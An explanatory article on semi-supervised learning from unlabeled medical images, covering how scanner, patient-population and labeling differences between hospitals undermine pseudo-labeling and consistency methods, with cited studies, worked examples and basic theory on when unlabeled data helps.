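# Distribution shift between hospitals and semi-supervised learning from unlabeled medical images

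## How models learn from unlabeled medical images, and what they assume

In semi-supervised learning, a model trains on a small set of labeled examples and a larger set of unlabeled ones. In medical imaging, a label is the answer an expert gave for an image, and the model is usually a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes in a scan and assigns a class either to the whole image, such as "malignant" or "benign", or to every pixel, to outline an organ or a tumor. Outlining in this way is called segmentation.

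Most of these methods assume that the labeled and unlabeled images come from one source. That is hard to arrange because hospitals use different scanners, follow different imaging protocols and treat different patients. Distribution shift is any difference between the distributions that two sets of images and labels come from. Its effect on a model depends a good deal on how the method derives a training signal from unlabeled images.

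### Few labels, many scans

Hospitals and clinics in England reported 50.8 million imaging tests in the year to March 2026, including 0.71 million CT scans and 0.41 million MRI scans in March alone (NHS England, *Diagnostic Imaging Dataset Statistical Release*, 2026). Routine care already produces these images, and a research team can collect them by querying a hospital's electronic records (Huang, Sidhom and colleagues, *Fix-A-Step*, 2023). But labeling them takes clinical staff with years of training, who often spend minutes on each image.

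Outlining organs by hand takes a long time. *AbdomenAtlas-8K* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a rate of 30 to 60 minutes per organ per CT scan. At an hour per organ, outlining eight organs in 8,000 scans would take 64,000 hours, or 30.8 years of forty-hour weeks. The team finished in three weeks by having existing models draft the outlines and a radiologist correct only the worst ones. This approach suits organs that models already outline fairly well, but there is much less to start from with a rare tumor.

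The experts are also busy. British demand for CT and MRI grew 8% in 2024 while the radiology workforce grew 4.7%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *NHS spent £1.4B on radiologist shortage fixes in 5 years*, which draws on figures from the Royal College of Radiologists. Labeled datasets therefore stay small. *Recent Advances and Clinical Applications of Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports that medical datasets usually hold fewer than 10,000 images, and that in many of them experts have labeled only a small percentage.

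### The training objective

Training means adjusting the weights $w$ to make a number, the loss, as small as possible. In semi-supervised learning the loss has two parts, which Huang and colleagues write as

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{(x,y)\in D^L}\ell^L\big(y, f_w(x)\big)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{x\in D^U}\ell^U(x;w)$$

Here $D^L$ is the labeled set, $D^U$ is the unlabeled set and $f_w(x)$ is the model's output for image $x$. The labeled loss $\ell^L$ is normally cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the expert's label. A probability of 0.9 on the right class gives a loss of 0.11, and 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The unlabeled loss $\ell^U$ contains no label $y$, so each method has to create its own target, and the methods differ mainly in how they do this.

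The weight $\lambda$ sets how much those manufactured targets count. At $\lambda=0$ only the labeled loss remains, so the model learns from the labeled images alone. This is the labeled-only baseline, and any claim that unlabeled images helped or hurt is a comparison with it. If the weight is too high, the unlabeled images disturb learning even on the labeled ones, and if it is too low, they contribute nothing. *Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) kept the weight at zero for the first 100 passes through the data and then raised it steadily to 3 by pass 600.

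The usual justification for training a model with a loss that doesn't use expert labels is that images of one class tend to form a cluster, as the survey *Learning with Limited Annotations* (Jiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains. The boundary between two classes should then run through the sparse region between clusters, and unlabeled images show where that region lies. Lee tested this idea on handwritten digits. A network trained on 600 labeled digits misread 8.57% of the test set, and adding the unlabeled digits cut that to 5.03%.

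### How five methods make their targets

Pseudo-labeling uses the model's own prediction on an unlabeled image as if it were an expert's label. Lee's version took the most probable class for every image, however doubtful. Later versions add a confidence threshold $\tau$, and Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, give the loss for $N$ unlabeled images as

$$\ell^U=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{b=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\max(q_b)\ge\tau\big]\;H(\hat q_b,\,q_b)$$

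The model first computes its class probabilities $q_b$ for image $b$. The most probable class becomes the pseudo-label $\hat q_b$. If its probability is below $\tau$, the bracket equals zero and the image does not contribute to this training step. Otherwise, the cross-entropy $H$ trains the model to assign that class a higher probability. With $\tau=0.95$, a chest X-ray that the model scores 0.97 for pneumonia is used as a pneumonia case, while one with a top score of 0.80 is excluded until its top score reaches 0.95.

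The threshold checks only how confident the model is, so a scan from an unfamiliar machine that gets 0.97 for the wrong disease also passes. As Jiao and colleagues describe it, the resulting model cannot correct its own mistakes and amplifies them into confident, wrong pseudo-labels, a problem known as confirmation bias.

The mean teacher method uses two copies of one network. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, feed both copies the same image with different random noise and penalize the squared distance between their outputs:

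$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\eta,\eta'}\Big[\big\|f(x,\theta',\eta')-f(x,\theta,\eta)\big\|^2\Big]$$

The student has weights $\theta$ and noise $\eta$, the teacher $\theta'$ and $\eta'$. Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that lowers the loss, changes only the student. After each step $t$ the teacher moves a little way toward it:

$$\theta'_t=\alpha\,\theta'_{t-1}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_t$$

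The teacher is a running average of the student's past weights. Tarvainen and Valpola set $\alpha$ to 0.99 early in training, which averages over roughly the last hundred steps, and to 0.999 later, which averages over roughly the last thousand. The shorter average works better early on because the student improves quickly and its old weights soon become outdated. When trained on about 73,000 photographs of house numbers, 250 of them labeled, the method had an error rate of 4.35%, compared with 27.77% for a baseline trained only on the labeled images.

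This form of mean teacher has no confidence threshold, so every unlabeled image affects the student once the weight on the unlabeled loss rises above zero. A better teacher improves the student, which in turn improves the teacher. But if the teacher is wrong about a whole group of images, it can pass the error to the student, and averaging the student's weights into the teacher carries the error back.

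FixMatch joins the two ideas. The model predicts on a weakly altered copy of the image, one that has been flipped or shifted by up to 12.5%. If the top probability reaches 0.95, that class becomes the target for a strongly altered copy of the same image, with heavy distortions and a blanked-out patch:

$$\ell^U=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{b=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\max(q_b)\ge\tau\big]\;H\big(\hat q_b,\;p(y\mid\mathcal{A}(u_b))\big)$$

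Here $q_b$ comes from the weak copy and $\mathcal{A}(u_b)$ is the strong one, so the prediction on the easier view becomes the training target for the harder one. Few predictions reach 0.95 confidence early in training, so the unlabeled loss starts small and grows without a preset schedule. Sohn and colleagues ran the competing methods in the same code on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs in ten classes. With 250 labels, FixMatch misclassified 5.07% of test images, compared with 32.32% for mean teacher and 49.78% for plain pseudo-labeling.

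The method assumes that altering an image leaves the correct answer unchanged. This is usually true for photographs of cats and trucks, but in medical imaging, flips, rotations and crops often introduce clinically unrealistic artifacts, according to *Is Exchangeability better than I.I.D to handle Data Distribution Shifts* (2025). For example, mirroring a chest X-ray puts the heart on the wrong side.

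Noisy Student, introduced in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (Xie, Luong and colleagues, 2019), fully trains a teacher on labeled images only before it trains a student. The teacher then labels the unlabeled images, which are left undistorted, with its own noise switched off. A new student, at least as large as the teacher, trains on both sets under heavy noise, with distorted images and random parts of its network turned off. The student becomes the next teacher, and the cycle repeats. The labels stay fixed for a whole round, so they never come from a half-trained model. Xie and colleagues regard such labels as the weakness of methods that label images while the student is training. However, the teacher's labeling mistakes also stay fixed for the whole round.

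After three rounds of training with 300 million unlabeled photographs, Xie and colleagues' model reached 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labeled photographs, compared with 85.0% for the best earlier network of the same family. To prepare the unlabeled photographs, they dropped every image on which a first model's confidence was 0.3 or less, because these images usually came from outside the benchmark's domain. They then filled each class to 130,000 images, using duplicates where necessary, so that the unlabeled set would match the labeled one.

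Cross pseudo supervision is a segmentation method. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Semantic Segmentation with Cross Pseudo Supervision*, train two networks of identical structure from different starting weights. Each network outputs probabilities $p_1$ or $p_2$ for every pixel and converts them into a hard label map $y_1$ or $y_2$. Each map then serves as the target for the other network:

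$$\ell^U=\ell_{ce}(p_1,\,y_2)+\ell_{ce}(p_2,\,y_1)$$

with $\ell_{ce}$ the cross-entropy, averaged over pixels and images. A single network that labels for itself did poorly in their tests, because it drifts toward its own pseudo-labels even when those are wrong. A second network makes different mistakes and pulls it back. On street scenes with one image in sixteen labeled, the method beat the labeled-only baseline by 4.89 points of mean intersection over union, which divides the area that prediction and truth share by the area they cover together.

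This protection is limited because the two networks can correct each other only where they disagree. Both learn from the same labeled scans, so if those scans all come from one machine, both may fail in the same way on images from another machine.

### The i.i.d. assumption and how hospitals break it

In all five methods, expert knowledge of the task enters only through the labeled images. Passing it on to the unlabeled ones is reasonable if the two sets are alike, and the i.i.d. assumption (independent and identically distributed) states exactly how alike. For $n$ labeled and $m$ unlabeled images,

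$$(x_i,y_i)\sim P(X,Y),\quad i=1,\dots,n\qquad\qquad u_j\sim P(X),\quad j=1,\dots,m$$

where every draw is independent and $P(X)=\sum_y P(X,y)$ is the image part of the same distribution $P$. The images that the model meets in use should come from $P$ as well. Write $P_L$ for the distribution behind the labeled set and $P_U$ for the one behind the unlabeled set, whose labels exist even though nobody has recorded them. The assumption then requires $P_L(X,Y)=P_U(X,Y)$.

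A mammography study shows that this can fail in several ways at once. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025) took models trained on images from Duke University and tested them on images from Emory University and a software vendor.

Under covariate shift, the labeled and unlabeled images look different, $P_L(X)\neq P_U(X)$, but the same image would get the same label, so $P(Y\mid X)$ does not change. At Duke, 63 of the 78 test images came from GE machines and the rest from Hologic machines, while all 103 at Emory came from Hologic machines.

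Prevalence shift means that diseases occur in different proportions in the labeled and unlabeled data, so $P_L(Y)\neq P_U(Y)$. Malignant masses appeared in 46% of the Duke test images (36 of 78) but only 26% of Emory's (27 of 103). A model that has learned Duke's proportion will tend to label too many ambiguous Emory masses malignant, and its pseudo-labels will have the same bias.

Differences in labeling practice change the label the same image would receive, so $P_L(Y\mid X)\neq P_U(Y\mid X)$. At Duke, one specialist judged the edges of every mass, while at Emory several radiologists did so during routine screening. The Emory radiologists also seem to have drawn looser boxes around the masses. Because unlabeled images have no labels to compare with the model's predictions, this difference can go unnoticed throughout training. It shows up in testing, when a model trained on one hospital's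 labels is evaluated against another's.

Terms for distribution shift vary between authors. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) call differences between scanners acquisition shift and differences in labeling annotation shift, and they match the term covariate shift to differences in the patient population. In *Semi-supervised Deep Learning for Image Classification with Distribution Mismatch*, Calderon-Ramirez, Yang and Elizondo (2022) call differences in labeling concept shift, and they add the case where the unlabeled set contains diseases that the labeled set lacks.

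Shifts can also do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. Castro and colleagues imagine a prostate cancer model trained on sharp 3-tesla MRI scans of mostly younger men, then used on ordinary 1.5-tesla scans of an older population. The model may learn to use image quality to predict cancer.

Labeling habits also affect the standard measure for segmentation, the Dice score. For a predicted outline $A$ and an expert's outline $B$,

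$$\text{Dice}(A,B)=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

where the bars count pixels. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1, or 100%, for a perfect match. If the expert marks 1,000 pixels, the model marks 800 and they share 720, the score is 1,440/1,800, or 0.80. Now suppose a model reproduces its own hospital's 1,000-pixel outline exactly, and the expert at the next hospital draws the same tumor generously, at 1,200 pixels with the smaller outline inside. The score is 2,000/2,200, or 0.91. The missing 0.09 comes from drawing habits alone.

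### Four places to get unlabeled images

Suppose hospital A supplies the labeled images and the model will be used either there or at hospital B. Hospital C neither supplies labeled images nor uses the model. Experiments on unlabeled images then fall into four arrangements.

| Unlabeled images | Labels from | Unlabeled images from | Model used at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-hospital | A | A | A or B |
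| Target-hospital | A | B | B |
| Outside | A | C | A or B |
| Pooled | A | several hospitals at once | A, B or several |

Nearly all the gains quoted above come from the first row, or from its equivalent in everyday photographs. Researchers take one dataset, hide most of its labels and test on more images of the same kind, so the i.i.d. assumption holds by construction. Noisy Student is the exception, though its filtering restored much of the match between labeled and unlabeled images. Gains measured within a single dataset are good evidence about new patients at hospital A but weak evidence about hospital B, whose images were not used.

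When the unlabeled images come from the target hospital, the labeled and unlabeled training data come from different distributions. The model can then train on images from the scanner it will be used with, which isn't possible with unlabeled images from the original hospital. However, the pseudo-labels come from a model that has had no correct labels for that scanner. Accurate pseudo-labels help the model adapt to hospital B, while inaccurate ones teach it errors on that hospital's images. Jiao and colleagues call testing on the same scans that served as unlabeled training images transductive, and testing on new scans inductive. Success in the transductive case need not extend to future patients.

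When the unlabeled images come from an outside hospital, such as hospital C, the risk of wrong pseudo-labels remains, but the model no longer trains on images from hospital B's scanner. Any benefit has to come from the added variety. Huang and colleagues note that when labeled and unlabeled images do not match, standard methods often predict worse than a model trained only on the labeled images. A gain from target-hospital images is therefore weak evidence that images from hospital C would help.

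According to *Is Exchangeability better than I.I.D to handle Data Distribution Shifts*, pooling adds statistical power and diversity but also introduces scanner and population differences into the training set. The training method affects how much each hospital contributes. If a pooled set holds 10,000 scans each from hospitals A and C, and a confidence threshold admits 80% of the scans from A and 30% of those from C, the model trains on 8,000 scans from A and 3,000 from C. C's share falls from 50% to 27%. Mean teacher, which has no threshold, would use all 20,000 scans. Two teams could therefore pool data from the same hospitals and report opposite results without either having made a mistake.

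## Measurements of how images and patients differ between hospitals

If images from two hospitals followed the same distribution, a program could tell them apart only by guessing. With equal numbers of images from hospitals A and B, the best accuracy any program can reach is

$$\text{accuracy}^{*}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}\big(P_A(X),P_B(X)\big)$$

The total variation distance (TV) between two hospitals' image distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of images. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Training a network to identify which hospital an image came from directly tests the i.i.d. assumption that images from both hospitals follow the same distribution.

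### Naming the hospital from the image

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether a neural network could identify the source of chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. It correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images (99.95%) and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%). One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. But cropping out the token would probably not have hidden the hospital, because when Zech and colleagues divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

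Brain MRIs also differ between sites, even when the scanners and volunteers are similar. *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data* (Glocker, Robinson and colleagues, 2019) compared 296 healthy volunteers from each of two British studies, matched for age and sex. Both studies used 3-tesla Siemens scanners with similar settings. The team removed the skull from each image, evened out the brightness, aligned the brains and put all intensities on one scale. The differences between the studies' images were not obvious to the eye, but a simple classifier still identified the study with 96.96% accuracy. When the alignment also stretched every brain to a common size, accuracy rose to 98.82%, which implies a total variation distance of about 0.98 or higher between the two studies' images.

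Brain scans carry a signature of the center that produced them, which can be detected without a trained neural network. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, shrank scans from six centers to 12×12×12 blocks, too coarse to show much anatomy, and gave them to a linear classifier. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.95 for identifying the center and only 0.33 for the person's sex. Networks with random, untrained weights also preserved the center's signature, and removing the effects of age, sex and diagnosis from the networks' outputs left at least 95% of the center score. Unrecorded differences between the volunteers, such as how much they moved, could still contribute.

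The usual test collection for tissue slides is The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), an American archive of tumor samples from many hospitals. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) trained networks to identify which hospital contributed each slide, for six cancers. They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The networks scored 0.964 to 0.998, depending on the cancer. A model given only patient and tumor characteristics averaged 0.623, so most of the signal probably comes from how the laboratories made the slides.

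Newer models still pick up differences between hospitals. Pathology foundation models are networks trained on very large collections of slides, mostly without labels, for others to reuse. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, found that a simple classifier on top of one such model, Phikon-v2, identified the medical center with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, tested 20 models on slides from 34 centers and found robustness deficits in all of them. Accuracy in identifying the hospital ranged from 88% to 98%, according to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part in the study.

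### What physically changes

An MRI scanner sends radio pulses into the body and records the signal that hydrogen nuclei return. Operators set the repetition time TR between pulses and the echo time TE between a pulse and the recording. For a basic spin-echo sequence, a tissue's brightness is roughly

$$S\propto\rho\,\big(1-e^{-TR/T_1}\big)\,e^{-TE/T_2}$$

where $\rho$ is the tissue's hydrogen density, and $T_1$ and $T_2$ describe how fast its signal recovers and fades. Suppose two tissues have the same density but $T_1$ values of 800 and 1,300 milliseconds, and TE is short enough to ignore. At a TR of 500 milliseconds the first tissue looks 46% brighter than the other, and at 800 milliseconds it looks 38% brighter. Radiologists would call both images T1-weighted and read them in the same way. Stronger magnets lengthen $T_1$, so identical settings also give different contrast at 1.5 and 3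 tesla. Manufacturers then add their own receiver coils and processing software, much of it proprietary.

CT is better standardized because its brightness scale is fixed, with water at 0 and air at −1,000, so a given tissue gets a similar value on any calibrated machine. But hospitals choose different filters for reconstruction, the step that turns X-ray measurements into a picture. Sharp filters bring out edges along with noise, and smooth filters suppress both. Slice thickness also changes how small findings look. If a 3-millimeter nodule with a value of 40 sits in a 5-millimeter slice of lung at −800, the two values average to about −296, and the nodule looks like a faint haze. Doctors often inject a contrast agent before the scan, and the delay between injection and scan affects the image too. Some liver tumors are brighter than the liver around them half a minute after the injection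 and darker a minute later.

Ordinary X-rays vary in beam energy, dose and angle, and in how the hospital stores the image. Portable machines usually send the beam from front to back, which makes the heart look larger. Ultrasound depends most on the person doing the scan, who chooses the probe, frequency, gain and angle. Higher frequencies show finer detail but do not reach as deep.

Howard and colleagues describe how tissue slides change at every stage of preparation. Technicians either freeze the tissue or fix it in formalin and embed it in wax, and each method leaves different artifacts. They then stain it with hematoxylin, which colors cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which colors most of the rest pink. Staining recipes and timing differ between laboratories. Slide scanners also differ in color calibration, resolution and compression.

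These differences are all covariate shifts as long as an expert would give the same answer on either image. If a thick CT slice also hides the nodule from the radiologist, the recorded label changes from "nodule" to "none", so the scanner difference also causes a difference in labeling.

Scanning the same people or tissue on several machines separates the effect of the machine from differences between patients, which comparing two hospitals' archives cannot do. *A multi-site, multi-modal travelling-heads resource for brain MRI harmonisation* describes 20 volunteers, each scanned on six 3-tesla machines from three manufacturers, and *SCORPION* (2025) offers 480 tissue samples, each scanned on five devices. *Cross-vendor reliability of functional and structural brain connectivity in a travelling cohort* (2026) compared scans of the same volunteers on a Siemens and a Philips scanner. The scanner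 accounted for 11.8% of the variance in functional connections between brain regions and 7.9% in structural ones. An earlier study across eight sites had put the functional figure at 2.5%, and imperfectly matched settings and different head coils may explain part of the difference. *Harmonization of diffusion MRI on healthy subjects using NeuroCombat and LongCombat* found significant variation even between scanners of the same brand in the same hospital, run by the same staff.

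### How far accuracy falls

A network can recognize a hospital by a mark in its images that is irrelevant to the diagnosis, so how easily it tells hospitals apart is a poor guide to how much worse it will perform at a new one. In *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, Aubreville (2021) trained detectors to find dividing cells in images of 200 breast tumors from four slide scanners. Performance halved when a detector was trained on one scanner and tested on another. A standard measure of the distance between image sets, based on how well a classifier can tell them apart, did not reflect the drop.

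The table lists some of the drops in performance for ordinary supervised models. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score from 0 to 1, and macro-F1 is the average F1 across classes.

| Source | Task and training data | Tested on the same source | Tested on another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zech and colleagues | Pneumonia, NIH X-rays | AUC 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai) |
| Zech and colleagues | Pneumonia, Mount Sinai X-rays | AUC 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH) |
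| Glocker and colleagues | Sex from size-matched brain MRI | 81.1% correct | 62.2% |
| Aubreville | Dividing cells, one slide scanner | F1 0.683 | 0.325 |

*The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2024) has the widest comparison across kinds of scan. Guo and colleagues split seven public datasets by scanner manufacturer, trained on one part and tested on both. AUC fell in 10 of the 13 comparisons, by an average of 0.097 for MRI, 0.067 for X-ray and 0.02 for CT. They attribute the small drop for CT to its standardization.

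That ranking of imaging types is weaker than it looks. Most of the average MRI drop comes from a single prostate experiment, in which the score of a model trained on Siemens scans fell from 0.791 to 0.505 on other makes. Without that experiment, the MRI drop is 0.034, close to the CT drop. The X-ray result comes from one dataset, and the comparison included no ultrasound. When the prostate model was trained on the other makes and tested on Siemens, its score fell by only 0.035, so the drop between the same two scanner groups can depend heavily on which group is used for training.

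*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* (2026) tested seven models on soft-tissue tumors under controlled changes of stain and scanner. The foundation models UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN were robust, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied staining. De Jong and colleagues had found that two of these, UNI-v2 and Virchow, place images from the same center closer together than images of the same cancer type. Evidently, a model can diagnose well even when its representations depend strongly on the hospital.

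For pseudo-labeling, a model's confidence at the new hospital matters as much as its accuracy. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, trained simple classifiers on top of 15 existing networks to sort white blood cells, using one public image collection, and tested them on three others. Macro-F1 was at least 0.98 on the original collection and 34% to 72% lower on the others. The average gap between the classifiers' confidence and their accuracy grew from 0.004 to 0.35. The classifiers made errors with high confidence, and such errors can pass the confidence threshold used to select pseudo-labels.

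### Harmonization and its limits

Harmonization means adjusting images, or measurements taken from them, to remove scanner differences. The standard method in brain imaging, ComBat, corrects each measurement's average and spread hospital by hospital. For a measurement $y$ from hospital $i$, the adjusted value is

$$y^{\text{adj}}=\frac{y-m-\gamma_i}{\delta_i}+m$$

Here $m$ is the expected value for someone of that age, sex and diagnosis, $\gamma_i$ is how much the hospital's scanner adds to the measurement, and $\delta_i$ is the factor by which it multiplies the spread. Suppose a patient's cortex, the brain's outer layer, measures 2.7 millimeters thick where 2.5 is expected, and the scanner adds 0.1 millimeters and multiplies the spread by 1.25. The adjusted thickness is 2.58 millimeters.

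In semi-supervised learning, $m$ can't account for diagnosis because the unlabeled scans come without one. If hospital A treats more dementia patients than hospital B, their thinner cortex affects the estimate of $\gamma_A$, and the adjustment removes a real sign of disease along with the scanner effect.

In the study of volunteers on Siemens and Philips machines, ComBat reduced the scanner's share of the variance for group averages but not for individuals, and a diagnostic model has to work on individuals. Removing the hospital signal from inside a network can also make it perform worse. Rahbar deleted the directions in a network's output that a linear classifier used to recognize the hospital. Performance did not suffer when the network gave one label per scan, but segmentation got worse.

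Stain normalization recolors slides toward a common standard, but it doesn't remove all the differences between hospitals. Howard and colleagues could still identify the hospital with an average AUC above 0.85 after every normalization method they tried, because differences in texture remained. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), Kömen and colleagues found that performance still dropped between centers when they combined stain normalization with a statistical correction of the models' outputs.

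Further training has worked better. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised every model's score on the robustness index of Kömen and colleagues by 0.048 to 0.366. The index measures how strongly biology, relative to the hospital, determines which images a model treats as similar. Scores converged at about 0.9, where 1 is full robustness, and the models became only slightly worse at separating tissue classes.

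Harmonization can also fail because the patients differ. A common adjustment that needs no labels takes each feature of the new hospital's images, subtracts its average over those images, and divides by its spread. Sharma and Tapadiva found that this helped when the five cell types were equally common. But real blood samples consist mostly of neutrophils, so the average mostly reflects neutrophils, and subtracting it distorts the features of every other cell type. With a realistic mix, the adjustment lowered macro-F1 by 0.07. They then used pseudo-labels to estimate an average for each cell type and weighted the types equally, which raised macro-F1 by 0.059 on average across 18 combinations of image collection and cell mix.

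### Who the patients are

The three sources in the study by Zech and colleagues show how far patient populations can diverge.

| | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean age in years | 46.9 | 63.2 | 49.6 | Covariate |
| Female | 43.5% | 44.8% | 57.3% | Covariate |
| Pneumonia | 1.2% | 34.2% | 1.0% | Prevalence, perhaps labeling |
| Fluid around the lungs | 11.9% | 46.1% | 3.7% | Prevalence, perhaps labeling |
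| Enlarged heart | 2.5% | 33.7% | 8.6% | Prevalence, perhaps labeling |

Much of this difference comes from which patients are referred for imaging. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while every Indiana image came from an outpatient. The labels also differ, because NIH and Indiana used stricter criteria. At Mount Sinai, a text-reading program labeled images from radiologists' reports and counted pneumonia as present if the radiologist explicitly mentioned it as a possibility. Zech and colleagues could not determine how much of the gap between pneumonia rates of 34.2% and 1.2% comes from sicker patients and how much from looser labels, because labels of this kind can't separate the two.

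Ethnic mix varies just as widely. *Towards interpretable prediction of recurrence risk in breast cancer* compares the Carolina Breast Cancer Study, in which 52.0% of participants are Black and the mean age is 51.5, with the breast cancer patients in TCGA, of whom 15.9% are Black and the mean age is 58.6. Differences in ancestry and age are in themselves covariate shift, since they change which images a hospital sees rather than how an image should be labeled, but other factors usually change with them. Howard and colleagues point out that African American women more often have breast tumors that lack all three of the receptors doctors test for, so a different ethnic mix also causes prevalence shift for a model that predicts receptor status.

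Differences in disease severity can also be either covariate shift or prevalence shift, depending on the task. Howard and colleagues found that cancer stage varied between hospitals in all six cancers they studied. This variation is covariate shift for a model that only has to find the tumor, but prevalence shift for a model that predicts the stage.

If hospitals have different disease rates, a model that can recognize which hospital an image came from can use that to predict disease. Zech and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 patients each from Mount Sinai and NIH and varied only the pneumonia rates. With a rate of 5% at both hospitals, AUC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, AUC rose to 0.899 on new patients from the same two hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This experiment is the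 best evidence that prevalence differences alone harm performance at a new hospital, because the scanners, hospitals and overall disease rate stayed the same.

### Gaps inside one hospital

Unlabeled images can break the i.i.d. assumption even when they come from the same hospital as the labeled images. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors on 6,254 test images. The wards used Konica Minolta machines, and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines, whose images the archive stored with black and white reversed. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. A team that labeled ward images and added unlabeled emergency images would therefore introduce both covariate shift and prevalence shift.

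A model's performance can also drop over time within one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a COVID-19 model on X-rays from one institution and measured an AUC of 0.76 on test X-rays from the same place. The AUC was 0.67 on a second set from that institution, whose collection ran almost eleven months longer. The drop could be due to changes in patients or practice over those months, or to chance in how the team first divided its patients between training and testing.

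The researchers' choice of which cases to label may matter more than differences in scanners or patients. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 chest X-rays, 500 of them with pneumonia, and a team labels 200 with pneumonia and 200 without, to give the model enough examples of both. Pneumonia then makes up 50% of the labeled set but only 3.1% of the remaining images (300 of 9,600). The prevalence differs by a factor of 16, even though both sets come from the same scanners and patient population.

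Teams also tend to label the clear cases. For their lung CT experiment, Guo and colleagues kept only nodules with the lowest or highest malignancy rating. This gives clean labels, but an unlabeled archive would still contain many doubtful nodules, and a model that had never trained on such cases would have to pseudo-label them.

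## Theory: when unlabeled images can help and when they can harm

A model can learn $P(X)$, the distribution of images, from unlabeled images, but diagnosis depends on $P(Y\mid X)$, the probability of each label given an image. Unlabeled images can therefore help only if $P(X)$ carries information about $P(Y\mid X)$, and every semi-supervised method assumes some such link. Pooling images from different hospitals changes $P(X)$ for reasons that may have nothing to do with disease.

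### Clusters and the gaps between them

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, state two common assumptions that link $P(X)$ to $P(Y\mid X)$. Under the cluster assumption, images in the same cluster of $P(X)$ have the same label. Under the low-density separation assumption, the decision boundary, where $P(Y\mid X)$ crosses 0.5, lies where $P(X)$ is small. FixMatch relies on the low-density assumption. It trains a model to give the same answer for an image before and after heavy distortion, which pushes the boundary away from the unlabeled images.

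A small example shows how both can fail. Suppose a program reduces each chest X-ray to two measurements, cloudiness $s$ and brightness $b$. Each has a standard deviation of 1 among patients at the same hospital who are all ill or all healthy. Illness raises the average cloudiness from 0 to 2. Average brightness depends only on the scanner, and is 0 at hospital A and 10 at hospital B. Half the patients at each hospital are ill. The best rule calls a patient ill when $s$ exceeds 1, and it is wrong for 16% of patients at either hospital.

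The pooled images form two clusters, one for each hospital. The cluster assumption fails because each cluster holds as many ill patients as healthy ones, so a model that gives all of hospital B's images one label is wrong for half of them. The low-density assumption fails because the emptiest region is the gap between the hospitals at $b=5$, while the correct boundary, $s=1$, cuts through both clusters at their densest point. The density is highest there because two equal bell curves two standard deviations apart add up to a single peak midway between them.

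Labels from hospital A do not prevent this failure. They constrain the boundary among A's images, but a flexible network can learn a boundary that follows $s=1$ through A's cluster and then turns into the empty gap, leaving all of B's images on one side. That boundary fits the labels as well as the correct one and passes through fewer unlabeled images, so a method that favors boundaries in sparse regions will favor it.

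The outcome depends on whether illness or the choice of scanner changes cloudiness more. If illness raised cloudiness by 10 and the scanners differed by only 2, the clusters would separate ill from healthy patients, and both assumptions would hold for the pooled images. Real chest X-rays may be closer to the case where the scanner difference is larger, since Zech and colleagues found that their networks recognized the hospital far more reliably than they recognized pneumonia.

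### How many labels unlabeled images can save

Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008), in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, gave the learner perfect knowledge of $P(X)$, which is more than any archive of unlabeled images could provide. They then asked how many labels this saves if nobody assumes anything about how labels relate to $P(X)$. Their simplest case has one measurement and a rule that calls everyone on one side of a threshold ill. Suppose some threshold is perfect, and the learner wants an error below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. The number of labels needed is roughly

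$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\ \text{ from labels alone,}\qquad \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon}\ \text{ with } P(X)\text{ known}$$

Reaching an error below 1% with 95% certainty takes 300 labels without the unlabeled images and 150 if we know everything about them. That knowledge saves at most about half of the labels.

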